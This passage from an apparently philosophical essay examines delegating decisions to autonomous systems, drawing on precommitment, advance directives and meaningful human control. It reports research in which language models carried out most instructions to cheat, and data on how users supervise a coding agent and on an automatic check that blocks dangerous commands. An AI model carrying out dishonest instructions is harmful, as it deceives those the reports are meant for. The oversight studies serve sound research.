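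Ana could preserve all this by keeping the cable and steering one survey in ten herself. Her employer would lose some of the savings that made stage D attractive, so anyone who compares the stages should count that loss as a cost of delegating. If the employer leaves it out, stage D will look cheaper than it is, because part of the savings comes from Ana's loss of power.

### Tracking and tracing

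The demand for "meaningful human control" came out of debates about autonomous weapons, and diplomats and campaigners used the phrase for some years without an agreed definition. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) defined it by adapting Fischer and Ravizza's theory. On that theory, a person has the control that responsibility requires when her action comes from a process that is her own and responds to reasons.

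Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *tracking* condition applies the first half of this to machines. It requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. Their *tracing* condition requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation who understands what the system can do and appreciates her own moral responsibility for it.

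Neither condition requires anyone to be at the controls. Battaglia adds that a person who is present may be able to affect only some parts of a system, and that the parts she can't affect may matter more. At stage B, if Ana approves the vehicle's proposals without reading them, her presence does not make it respond to her reasons. At stage C, a carefully written rule makes it respond to her concern for whales most of the time, even though she is miles away.

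One way to test for tracking is to change a fact that matters to Ana and see whether the vehicle's behaviour changes. When the whale approaches from 2.1 kilometres away, the vehicle at stage C carries on exactly as it would if the whale were swimming away, so tracking fails for that whale, even if it succeeds for nearly all the others.

The learning system at stage D may pass this test and still fail the condition. Suppose the surveyors whose records it learned from went quiet for approaching whales mainly when a government observer was on board. The system may have learned that pattern too, and would then go quiet for the approaching whale only when its log listed an observer. To find this out, Ana would have to suspect it and vary the observer as well as the whale.

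Tracing is also harder at stage D. The developers might know that their system often misses whales that seldom call, and Ana might know that mothers and calves visit this site in spring, without either knowing what the other knows. Together they would know enough to foresee the accident, but no one person would understand the system well enough to meet the condition, which makes a responsibility gap more likely. Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues see a similar problem in networks of machines that feed information and decisions into each other, and they think people must be able to trace the inputs and outputs at every point.

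These conditions are too weak to ensure Ana's self-rule, though, because the human who meets them need not be her. If the vehicle responds to its manufacturer's reasons, and one of the manufacturer's engineers understands it and accepts responsibility for it, it is under meaningful human control even if Ana has no such control. That is reasonable in a theory designed to keep someone responsible for what weapons do. A version for self-rule would have to require that the system respond to her reasons and that she be the one who understands it. A careful stage C comes close to meeting these requirements, but stage D does so only if she has studied the system long enough to know what it will do with her two goals.

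### Near and distant reasons

In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (2020), Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio went on to order reasons by how close they are to the act. They were writing about dual-mode cars, which either a person or a computer can drive. A driver's intention to brake now is very close to what the car does. Her plan to be home by six is further away, and her general concern for safety is further still. The reasons can also belong to others, such as the car's designers or the society that makes the traffic laws.

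An ordinary car responds almost entirely to the driver's immediate intentions. If she turns the wheel, the car turns, even when this takes her into a ditch she had good reason to avoid. A machine can therefore follow someone's immediate intentions closely without doing what they want overall.

Ana's stages can also be described by where they fall in this ordering. At stage A the sonar responds to her intention to switch it off now. At stage C she has no such intention during the day, and the vehicle responds to a plan she made the evening before. At stage D, if all goes well, it responds to her general wish to do whales little harm. It might serve this wish better than she would on a day when she was tired and reached for the switch too late.

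Distant reasons leave much of a decision open. The aim of mapping as much as possible while doing whales as little harm as possible is consistent with going quiet at either five kilometres or five hundred metres. Before the vehicle can act, the distance has to come from something more specific, such as Ana's rule or what a system has learned from other people's surveys. So a person may be right that a machine responds to her values and still know very little about what it will do.

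### What users of AI agents keep

AI agents can show which parts of a decision people keep in practice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* follows a request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022 through the lower of its five levels. As an operator, the user plans the research herself, and the agent suggests search terms. As a collaborator, she edits the agent's plan, does some of the tasks, and can take over any of the agent's work at any time. As a consultant, she can comment, pause the agent and ask for changes, but may be unable to take over or edit its work directly.

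The *TrustX* framework, which adopts these levels, describes the approver as a user the agent contacts only when it needs approval in specified risky situations. The observer can only monitor. The user's ability to override, one of Ana's seven parts, already shrinks between collaborator and consultant, well before the top of the scale.

The role names can mislead. Ana at stage B is an approver in the everyday sense, but the vehicle asks her about every proposal for the sonar, while the scheme's approver is consulted only occasionally. An agent that waits for approval before acting on any suggestion fits the operator's level better. Yet the scheme's operator does her own planning, and at stage B the vehicle produces all the options. Stage B therefore spans several levels, because the scheme groups together parts of a decision that can be delegated separately. *Defining AI Agents* shows that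 some scales name their levels after the agent's role instead, which adds to the confusion. "Consultant" on such a scale means an AI that helps when a person asks it to, while on the user-centred scale it means a person whom the AI asks.

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, estimates how users and the company's coding agent, Claude Code, divided decisions in about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic used an AI model to identify the meaningful decisions in the transcripts and classify them by who made them. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only about 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. Most users seem to have set the goal and left much of the method to the agent, which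 is roughly goal delegation. But these percentages don't measure how much each decision mattered. A user who made nine trivial planning decisions and left one important one to the agent would be counted as making 90 per cent of them.

People also supervise differently as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Anthropic infers that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

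That may be right, but the evidence is indirect. People who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start than those who gave up. Also, not every interruption is an override. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17 per cent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much.

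Users examine an agent's plans much more closely than its single actions. They approve 97 per cent of requests to carry out a single action but reject 39 per cent of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most single actions are probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone does not show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had an outside firm run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. The firm replaced one request partway through each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in the session to about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests. An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

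Anthropic published these results to justify replacing human approval with the automatic check. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and the comparison leaves out how often the check blocks harmless actions the user wanted. Even so, the decline over a session is what one would expect if people get used to pressing a button. The decline suggests that Ana's entry for "choosing" at stage B depends heavily on how often the vehicle requests her approval. She might have more control over what happens to the whales if she reviews six proposals a day about where and when to survey than if she reviews sixty an hour about the sonar.

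By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had already written a standing rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Anthropic considers many of these rules equivalent in practice to allowing any command. A user who wrote one to save herself a few clicks may not have realised how much she was allowing.

From 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new sessions on several of its subscription plans. Users who had already chosen a different setting kept it, and anyone else can switch back with a keystroke. They can therefore take the decision back far more easily than Ana can after her employer has sold the cable. But for everyone who keeps the default, Anthropic has decided who approves the agent's actions.

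## Deciding now what will be done later

Suppose Ana will steer the vehicle live on Tuesday, as at stage A, and on Monday evening she decides to cut the sonar whenever a whale comes within two kilometres. This case involves delay without delegation, because she makes the decision and carries it out herself about twelve hours later.

Her knowledge may change overnight, for example if a passing ship reports a mother and calf near the site. Her values may change too, and she may wake up caring more or less about whales than she did on Monday. She can still revoke the decision unless something prevents it, such as a time lock that she could fit herself to hold the sonar at low power until Tuesday night. Without such a lock, she can change her mind at any moment, and it is doubtful that making the decision reduced her autonomy at all.

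At stage C she has no override, so nothing she learns or comes to care about during the day makes any difference to the sonar. The delay matters only because things can change in the meantime and she can't act on the change.

### Plans that a person can still change

The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that people decide things ahead of time partly because deliberation takes time and effort, which they often lack when the moment comes. They also need to coordinate, both with each other and with themselves. If Ana settles on two kilometres on Monday, she doesn't have to argue with herself over every call on Tuesday, and the ship's navigator can allow for some pauses.

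Bratman's *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017) considers what it is to govern one's thought and action over time as well as at one moment. People do this largely through partial plans. A plan settles one question, raises others about means, and rules out some of the answers. Once Ana plans to keep away from whales, for instance, she can reject a survey line through their feeding ground without weighing it against the others. According to *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), norms also require plans to be consistent, include the means to their ends, and stay fairly stable. Stanford News' *Humans make plans to gain autonomy over their lives, Stanford scholar says* quotes Bratman as calling this kind of coherence "essential to our self-governance".

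If he is right, deciding early can increase a person's autonomy. Somebody who reopened every question each hour would decide by her mood at the time, and could hardly carry out a year-long project. But a person can also keep to a plan after the reasons for it have gone. Bratman thinks people usually leave their plans alone out of habit, without deliberating, so a sensible planner needs good habits about when to reconsider. Mindell showed such a habit when he left Ballard's search lines to look at a promising blob on the sonar. Stanford News suggests a comparison with courts, which give weight to earlier decisions but sometimes reverse them.

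This defence of planning supports Ana's Monday resolution better than it supports stage C, because Bratman's planner can reopen a question, and governing herself well partly means knowing when to do so.

### Ulysses and the ropes

In book 12 of the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. On the advice of the goddess Circe, he plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. When he hears the song he begs, but the crew tighten the ropes and the ship sails past.

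In *Ulysses unbound*, Jon Elster (2000) returned to precommitment, or self-binding, an idea he had drawn from this story two decades earlier. He argues that people can benefit from having fewer options. Verbeek (2007) gives the core of Elster's definition: a person commits herself if she acts now so that some of the options she would otherwise have later are gone and none are added. Ulysses could have stayed on the ship or swum to the Sirens, and the ropes leave him only the first option.

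Verbeek explains that, for Elster, a person prefers one thing to another if and only if she chooses it when she has the choice. If Ulysses prefers to swim to the Sirens, he therefore cannot choose to stay aboard, so he needs ropes rather than a firm resolution. Defenders of "resolute choice", such as Edward McClennen, disagree, because they think a rational person can stick to a plan even when it conflicts with what she now prefers. If they are right, Ana might hold to her two kilometres on Tuesday, despite a bonus for a complete map, simply because she had decided to.

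Binding oneself in advance can protect autonomy for someone who would not otherwise keep to a decision. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens' song and also to get home, and unbound he could have managed only one of these. By planning to be tied to the mast, he gained the option of doing both, though he gave up the option of going to the Sirens once he heard them. Some psychiatric patients make a similar arrangement, often called a Ulysses contract, in which they ask their doctors to treat them in a future episode of illness even if they refuse at the time.

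The crew still have to choose between two sets of orders from the same man. In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, Pelc (2026) says he often asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. A good answer is that the first Ulysses predicted the begging and knew what would cause it, so the crew learn nothing new from it. Ulysses will also be glad of the ropes once the song has faded. Having spoken first is not enough reason to trust him, since people often change their minds for good reasons, and the later instruction usually wins.

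Neither point would apply if he were shouting that the ship was about to hit a rock. He did not know about the rock when he gave the order, and he would not thank the crew for ignoring him. But the crew have wax in their ears, so they can't tell a warning from a plea to be untied. A commitment that protects a person from temptation may therefore also prevent her from acting on new information.

Ana's options shrink in this way at stage C, although she sent the vehicle out of contact to reach a distant site, not to restrain herself. Having no cable happens to protect her from the temptation of a bonus, but it also stops her from doing anything about the mother and calf.

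### Parfit's Russian nobleman

Ulysses changes his mind only while the Sirens' song lasts, but Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagined a change that might be permanent. A young Russian nobleman, a socialist, will inherit large estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he suspects that his ideals will fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise not to consent, even if he asks her to. In the passage that Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016) quotes, he tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard the man who asks for her consent as his "corrupted later self".

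By the time he inherits, his ideals have faded, and he tells his wife that he releases her from the promise. She may feel that he can't, because the man she made it to no longer exists.

In an earlier essay, *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) observes that most people seem to believe that any future person must be either them or someone else. But he thought that a person's identity over time consists in psychological and physical continuity, which comes in degrees. If the psychological connections between two stages of a life are weak enough, one may think of the later self as distinct from the earlier one, and the earlier self's commitments then bind the later self less.

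*Parfit and the Russians* uses this reasoning against the wife. The principle that only the self who received a promise can release her from it goes together with the principle that one self's promise cannot commit a different self. Yet the young man is trying to commit his middle-aged self to giving away an inheritance. If the two are so different that the older man cannot release the wife, it is hard to see how the younger man could give away the older man's land. A defender of Parfit might reply that the promise binds only the wife, who made it. Even so, she would be using it to give away land that, on this view, belongs to somebody other than the man she made the promise to.

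This is a good objection to treating the two selves as separate people. But the case is still difficult if they are one person, because the older man is not under a spell and may have changed his mind by thinking. Suppose he has seen moneylenders take the land from peasants on a neighbouring estate within a year of their receiving it. His younger self would have wanted to know this, so his wife could agree to revoke the document and still be loyal to the ideals behind it. She would not be loyal to them if she agreed because he had merely come to enjoy being rich. Her promise doesn't distinguish between the two cases, because he asked her to refuse him whatever he said. A more careful promise would have let her agree to revoke the document if it would no longer help the peasants.

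### Dworkin and Dresser on dementia

An advance directive is a set of instructions that a person writes for her medical care at a time when she may no longer be able to decide. Ronald Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, defended such instructions by appeal to what he called "precedent autonomy". (He was a legal philosopher, and not the Gerald Dworkin who wrote about the monastery.)

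Dworkin first asks why anyone should respect another person's choices. On the "evidentiary" view, the reason is that each person generally knows her own interests best. This gives little support to advance directives, since nobody is an expert on circumstances she has never been in. Dworkin rejects this view because autonomy also protects choices that a person knows to be against her interests, such as smoking or going without treatment so that someone else can have it. He prefers the "integrity" view, on which autonomy lets people shape their lives according to their own values. Someone who refuses in advance to have doctors prolong her life if she develops severe dementia is making a judgement about her life as a whole, and on the integrity view others should respect that judgement.

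Dworkin's test case is a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later asks for one. Dworkin compares him to Ulysses at the mast. After an accident, the man pleads for blood. If he is competent, Dworkin thinks the doctors should give it to him, even if they are confident that he will be appalled tomorrow, because the plea is a fresh exercise of his autonomy. If the accident has deranged him, giving him blood would violate his autonomy, because he has lost the capacity to revoke his earlier decision. He would feel the same regret the next day in both cases, so regret cannot explain why Dworkin treats them differently.

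By this reasoning, if the song only tempts Ulysses, he is like the Witness who finds that he wants to live, and the crew should untie him. They may leave him tied for the sake of his autonomy only if the song takes away his capacity to direct his life by his own values. A bonus would not take away Ana's capacity to do so. On Dworkin's account, then, if she gave in to temptation on Tuesday, her choice would still be an exercise of autonomy and would replace Monday's resolution.

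People with severe dementia have permanently lost the relevant capacity. Dworkin concludes that if such a patient once decided against life-prolonging treatment and now pleads for it, her own right to autonomy requires others to withhold it. He admits that this is austere and that carers may find they can't withhold it, or may have other good reasons to provide it, but he thinks they would then be acting against her autonomy. He also requires that the patient actually made a decision that contemplated her present circumstances. It isn't enough that refusing treatment would have been in character. By the same standard, Ana's rule doesn't count as a decision about the silent mother and calf, even if everyone who knows her is sure what she would have wanted.

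In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had met. She painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in no apparent order, and seemed extremely happy. Dworkin asked readers to imagine that she had earlier signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains that he distinguished experiential interests, which are in having enjoyable experiences, from critical interests, which are in having what one values become real. Margo's experiential interests favour treatment. Dworkin held that critical interests can outlast a person's awareness of them, so it makes sense to preserve a dead sailor's beautiful boat for his sake.

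Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, disagrees. She argues in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that others should sometimes disregard a directive that would hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in her life. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she points out that people often overestimate how much illness or injury will harm their well-being, and that many dementia patients adapt to a life they would once have found unacceptable. They may also have forgotten the values behind the directive and care about other things. In slides for the National Academies, she adds that enforcing a directive deprives people of the chance to revise their preferences in a new situation.

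The point about knowledge does not refute Dworkin's principle, because a woman could accept that she would be as happy as Margo and still not want her life to end that way. But someone who signs a directive because she expects constant misery is acting on a factual mistake rather than a judgement about the shape of her life. If Dresser is right about how common such mistakes are, many real directives have less authority than Dworkin's argument would give them, even if the argument is sound.

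The point about values is harder to settle because it depends on which abilities someone needs for her present wishes to count. Dworkin's standard includes both having values and being able to act on them. Agnieszka Jaworska, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, separates these two abilities. A patient with moderate Alzheimer's disease may still care deeply about her family, though her memory is too poor for her to work out what to do about it. Jaworska thinks her present values should then take priority over her former ones, and that the person deciding for her should help carry them out. Seana Shiffrin would go further and protect the choices of anyone who can still exercise her will. Margo would probably fail Dworkin's test and pass Shiffrin's. Whether she passes Jaworska's depends on whether she values her painting or merely likes it, which is difficult for others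 to tell.

The encyclopedia also describes views that give the earlier person authority even if she and the patient are barely connected. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock suggest that someone whose successor is no longer a person has something like a property right over that successor, much as people have some say over what happens to their corpses. Jaworska notes that this is controversial when the successor is conscious. Their view looks less like self-rule than Dworkin's does, because it gives one individual power over another.

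Unlike all these patients, Ana keeps her capacities throughout the day. If she changes her mind at noon, her later judgement counts and her rule loses its authority, even on Dworkin's account. The vehicle keeps following the old rule only because she cannot reach it.

### How well directives work in practice

Morrison (2020) reports in *Advance Directives/Care Planning* that 80 systematic reviews published by May 2018, covering more than 1,660 studies of advance directives and related planning, found only "limited and low-quality evidence" that these changed outcomes for patients, families or hospitals. About two-thirds of American adults had no directive. Morrison compares the effort to his family's 1975 Ford Pinto, a badly designed car that they kept repairing part by part. For example, when patients didn't tell their chosen proxies what they wanted, reformers introduced programmes to encourage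 those conversations, and when doctors couldn't find the documents, reformers introduced electronic ones.

One of his explanations is that choices people make when they are well, or about imaginary cases, leave out much of what later affects their decisions. Patients adapt to disability, want to live until a grandchild's wedding, or become afraid of death once it is close. He also thinks some people cannot know what they will want in a future they can't imagine.

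Others read the evidence more favourably. Montgomery, Hickman and colleagues, in *Response to Morrison, Advance Directives/Care Planning*, share Morrison's disappointment with the science but reject his conclusion. *Attitudes towards advance care planning amongst community-based older people in England* cites a review of 113 studies in which planning tended to go with fewer aggressive treatments and fewer hospital stays. *Advance directives among cognitively impaired persons who had an amyloid PET scan* reports better outcomes for people with dementia, including care that more closely matched their wishes. Morrison himself makes exceptions for nursing-home residents with advanced dementia and for frail older New Yorkers during the first wave of COVID-19. *Caught in a Loop with Advance Care Planning and Advance Directives* (Periyakoil, von Gunten and colleagues, 2022), which Morrison co-wrote,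 mentions less grief among the relatives who have to decide. Some of the favourable results are only associations, though, and people who write directives may already have been inclined to avoid hospitals.

A directive can also fail for reasons unrelated to time. If nobody reads it, or a hospital earns more by treating the patient, the decision may not be carried out. A different failure occurs when the patient now wants something she did not foresee, so the decision no longer matches her wishes. Most of these studies can't separate the two kinds of failure, so they don't show how much of the trouble comes from deciding in advance. The first kind is unlikely for Ana because her vehicle will follow the rule, but the second affects her as much as any patient.

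### Devitt's advance control directives

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) uses the patient's directive as a model for military commanders. Devitt proposes that, before an autonomous system goes out of reach, a commander should sign an "advance control directive" that governs what it may do. The directive is meant for systems that act too fast for people to follow, systems so slow that people stop paying attention, and groups of systems too large for one person to watch. The slow systems include long-range undersea surveillance, which is similar to Ana's survey.

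Before signing the directive, the commander tries out scenarios in simulation with lawyers, engineers and specialists in decision-making. The simulation slows down fast operations and speeds up slow ones, so that she faces each decision at a human pace. The directive describes the system and the conditions it suits. It also lists the missions and limits she authorises, her goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for what, and which records the system must keep. She uses those records to write the next directive. Devitt also wants commanders to plan for inaction, for example by deciding beforehand whether an autonomous vessel should help a stranded boat if doing so would reveal the vessel's position.

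Devitt argues that if a state considers a weapon justified, it should have a directive that sets out the justification and allows others to examine it. She doesn't argue that any particular weapon is justified, and she says the legal form still has to be worked out.

Devitt cites Morrison's evidence against her own model, and says that anyone who wants to deploy autonomous systems in confusing and unpredictable conflicts should take it seriously. She replies that machines differ from patients because people can restrict a machine to functions they are able to plan for, and it cannot change its mind about the agreement. This addresses failures to carry out a directive, but not a commander's failure to foresee what will happen. A machine's reliability may even make that failure worse, because a doctor can notice that a directive doesn't fit the patient. Devitt's own examples from military history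 suggest this too. She quotes Moltke's remark that no plan of operations reaches with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force, and mentions the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed phased plan nearly led the British to disaster.

A patient has her own life at stake, while a commander signs from a safe distance. Devitt argues that the commander would still be morally and legally responsible for the results, and may suffer lasting psychological harm if they are terrible. That gives her a reason to be careful, but a patient's directive has authority because it concerns her own life, and the commander's concerns people who never agreed to it. Precedent autonomy, as Dworkin describes it, gives the commander no right over them. Her directive can make her answerable for what the system does, which is mainly what Devitt wants from it, but it doesn't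 show that she was entitled to decide. The same is true of Ana, who has no right of self-rule over whales.

Devitt also holds that commanders must be autonomous when they sign, and draws on Kant and Mill to explain what this requires. If someone gave a commander only part of the relevant information to get a particular result, the commander would not be acting autonomously enough to be responsible. By that standard, if the vehicle's manufacturer had hidden from Ana how far the sonar carries, she would have set her two-kilometre rule less autonomously than she thought.

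### The cost of a rule in numbers

Some of what Ana loses by deciding early can be calculated. Let *s* be the situation around the vehicle during one hour, and let *a* be an act, either continuing with the sonar or stopping it. Let u(a,s) be the value that Ana places on act *a* in situation *s*, and r(s) the act that her rule selects there. Her loss is then

loss = E[max u(a,s)] − E[u(r(s),s)]

where the maximum is over *a*, and E stands for the average over all situations, weighted by their probabilities. The first term is what she would get if she saw each situation and chose the best act. The second is what she gets from her rule.

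In this invented example, the probability is 0.90 that no whale is nearby, 0.07 that one is nearby and the rule covers it, and 0.03 that one is nearby and the rule misses it. Continuing is worth 10 if no whale is nearby and −40 if one is. Stopping is always worth 0.

| Arrangement | No whale (0.90) | Whale the rule covers (0.07) | Whale the rule misses (0.03) | Average | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
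| Live choice | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Rule, with a link to Ana that works half the time | 10 | 0 | −20 | 8.4 | 0.6 |
| Rule alone | 10 | 0 | −40 | 7.8 | 1.2 |
| Fixed order to continue | 10 | −40 | −40 | 5 | 4 |

The average for the rule alone is 0.90 × 10 + 0.07 × 0 + 0.03 × (−40) = 7.8. The whole loss of 1.2 comes from the whales that the rule misses. With the link, Ana catches half of these whales, which halves the loss.

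Ana decides on the rule and the fixed order equally early, but she loses more than three times as many points with the order. Decision theorists would call the 4-point difference between the order and a live choice the value of perfect information. The rule recovers 2.8 of those points because Ana decided beforehand how the vehicle should use information it would collect later. A decision made in advance can therefore also use newer information, provided the person knew what kind to expect.

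The loss also depends on the stakes. If continuing near a whale were worth −300 instead of −40, the rule would average exactly 0, no better than leaving the sonar off all day. Simulations of the kind Devitt recommends could help. If Ana spent an extra evening on them and added clauses that reduced the probability of a missed whale from 0.03 to 0.01, the rule would average 8.6, slightly better than the original rule with its unreliable link. The new clauses might also silence the sonar when no whale is near, losing 10 each time. If this happened with a probability of 0.08, it would cancel out the improvement.

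The formula measures how closely the vehicle's behaviour fits Ana's judgement, however the fit came about. It does not measure her autonomy, which depends partly on whether her judgement produced that behaviour. A stranger could have written a rule that selects the same act in every situation, and it would also score 7.8. A manufacturer that had studied her past surveys might even produce a rule that scored 9, which would make her loss zero, although she had decided nothing about the whales and perhaps did not know that the vehicle had a rule. If she thought hard about a rule of her own, it might still score 6.

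The formula also requires a single set of values, which Ana may not have. Suppose she stops caring about whales overnight, so that on Tuesday she would value continuing at 10 in every situation. A live choice then averages 10 by Tuesday's values, and the rule averages only 9.3 because it stops the sonar for the whales it covers. By Monday's values, continuing in every situation averages 5, while the rule averages 7.8. The rule is therefore 0.7 worse than a live choice by Tuesday's values and 2.8 better by Monday's. The nobleman's wife would need to know which set of values to use, which no calculation can determine.

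### When the choice on the day is the worse one

So far the first term of the formula has assumed that Ana makes the best choice whenever she chooses live. Ulysses knew this would not be true of him. Suppose Ana's values stay the same, but when a whale is near and the bonus is on her mind, she continues anyway with probability *q*. Stage A now averages 9 − 4*q*, because whales are near with probability 0.10 and each lapse lowers the value by 40. The rule still averages 7.8, so it does better than live choice when *q* is above 0.3.

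The rule fails with three whales out of every ten, so Ana does better without it only if she gives in less often than that. If she gives in half the time, live choice averages 7, and the rule serves her values better than she would. How often people give in has to be measured by experiment. Fatigue and distraction would affect the figures in the same way as temptation.

A link to the ship is no longer an obvious improvement either. If Ana gives in on half of all occasions and can use the link to start the sonar as well as stop it, the average is 7 again in the hours when the link works. The average over all hours falls to 7.4, below the rule alone. If the link instead lets her stop the sonar but not restart it, she can't give in over a whale that the rule covers, and she can still protect some of the whales it misses. The link works for half of the missed whales and she stops the sonar for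 half of those, so three-quarters of the missed whales come to harm. The average is then 9 − 0.75 × 0.03 × 40, or 8.1, which is better than either the rule alone or live choice.

Ulysses could have used a similar arrangement, such as a signal that meant only "rock ahead", which the crew could check by looking. The nobleman could have let his wife revoke the document for the peasants' sake but not for his own. Such an arrangement works only if the person can predict which way she is likely to go wrong. Ana can do this easily because her bonus tempts her only to continue. If she also tended to panic at every distant call and stop the sonar for no reason, a link that could only stop it would give her a new way to spoil the map.

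## What experiments show about delegation and delay

Experiments have found that people sometimes act better through a machine than they do in person, and sometimes worse. Either could happen when Ana writes a rule in advance. If her bonus tempts her most when a whale is calling and the map is nearly finished, she may write a kinder rule the day before than she would follow in the moment. But hearing the whale may also restrain her, in which case she might write a harsher rule in her cabin than she could bear to carry out at the switch.

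### Reporting die rolls through a machine

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid 597 Americans, recruited online, to report ten die rolls each. Participants earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. They were randomly assigned to four groups. The first group saw each roll and typed in the result themselves, while the other three had a simple program report for them. The second group wrote a rule for each face of the die, such as "if it shows 2, report 2". The third chose one of three sets of example reports to train the program on, in which the reports were honest, sometimes inflated or always six. The fourth set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

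| How people reported | Honest, approximately | Nearest of Ana's stages |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 95% | A |
| Through explicit rules | 75% | C |
| By choosing training data | 50% | D |
| By setting a goal on a dial | 15% | D |

In a second study of 801 people, those offered a program could instead report for themselves. About half delegated, and their honesty was almost the same as in the table.

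Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to most people's wish to think of themselves as honest, which makes cheating uncomfortable. Someone who writes "if it shows 1, report 6" can hardly avoid noticing that she has ordered a lie, but if she turns a dial towards profit, she can leave the program to work out how to get there. Ana might similarly find it hard to write "keep the sonar on when a calf is two hundred metres away", but easy to nudge a dial from "protect whales" towards "finish the map", even though the vehicle might do the same thing in both cases.

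This explanation doesn't cover the fall from 95 to 75 per cent under explicit rules, because those rules left no room for vagueness. The researchers had not expected this fall. Perhaps it is easier to write a lie once, for a roll that hasn't happened, than to look at a 1 on the screen and type 6. Or perhaps people care less about a lie if a program submits it. The experiment can't separate these possibilities, because the people who wrote rules both delegated the report and decided on it in advance.

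The figure for the dial should also be read with caution. Only one of its seven positions counted as honest, so a person who set it at random would count as honest about 14 per cent of the time, close to the observed 15. The main results held when the researchers relabelled the dial and when they analysed the numbers reported instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest, but random settings would raise those numbers too. People probably weren't choosing at random, but the dial gave them more ways to be a little dishonest than the three sets of examples did, which may account for part of the drop from 50 to 15 per cent. The stakes were also tiny, at most 60 cents. The die appeared on a screen, where the experimenters could have checked it, which tends to make people more honest than they are with a die that only they can see.

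The form of the instruction seems to matter more than whether a machine receives it. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words for both a human agent and a language model. They classified about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, a share similar to that with explicit rules, and there was no clear sign that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. A tax game showed a small difference, with people wanting machines to declare 82.9 per cent of their income on average and human agents 85.0 per cent.

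The agents differed much more in how often they followed these instructions. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though they lost money by refusing. The four language models carried out about 95 per cent of them in the die game and 60 per cent in the tax game. All four models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. A ban on the specific lie, placed at the end of the user's instruction, reduced cheating more than general reminders about honesty did.

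A human delegate can therefore act as a check on the person who delegates. If Ana told a junior colleague to leave the sonar on for every whale, the colleague might refuse, like the soldier who thinks an order is wrong, but her vehicle would leave it on. Yet the vehicle gives her more control than the colleague does, because it does what she wants. If she has thought about the whales and decided she would rather have the bonus, her choice is bad, but it is still her own.

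Suppose Ana turns the dial towards the map only because this spares her from thinking about what will happen to the whales, and she would be ashamed of that motive if she noticed it. On Frankfurt's and Dworkin's accounts, she is then less autonomous than if she had written the harsh rule openly, because she is acting on a motive she doesn't endorse. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about moral emotions at the end of each study but found no clear pattern in the answers, so they can't say how many were in this position.

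People can also delegate by choosing an agent whose record they like. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues showed participants how various agents had reported earlier die rolls, and participants preferred the dishonest agents, whether human or machine. Ana could do the same by picking the system trained on the gas company's surveys. She would know roughly what distance to expect without ever having to state one.

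### Programming a vehicle in advance

De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019), in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, found that people who programmed a vehicle beforehand cooperated more than people who made the same decisions while driving. According to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019), 1,225 volunteers played computer versions of a social dilemma, a situation in which each person gains by being selfish but everybody does better if all cooperate. They could selfishly run the car's air conditioning for their own comfort or cooperate by leaving it off for the sake of the environment, according to Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*.

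The result surprised the researchers because earlier work on human intermediaries had led them to expect AI representatives to make people more selfish, Gratch told Military Embedded Systems. De Melo and colleagues conclude that programming makes short-term selfish rewards less salient, so people give more weight to the wider goal. They also found that personal experience influenced how people programmed, so Ana may write Wednesday's rule differently after a bad Tuesday. But the participants did not experience the discomfort of sitting in a hot car. Real discomfort might make drivers more selfish and widen the gap between them and programmers, or it might make programmers more selfish too once they had felt it.

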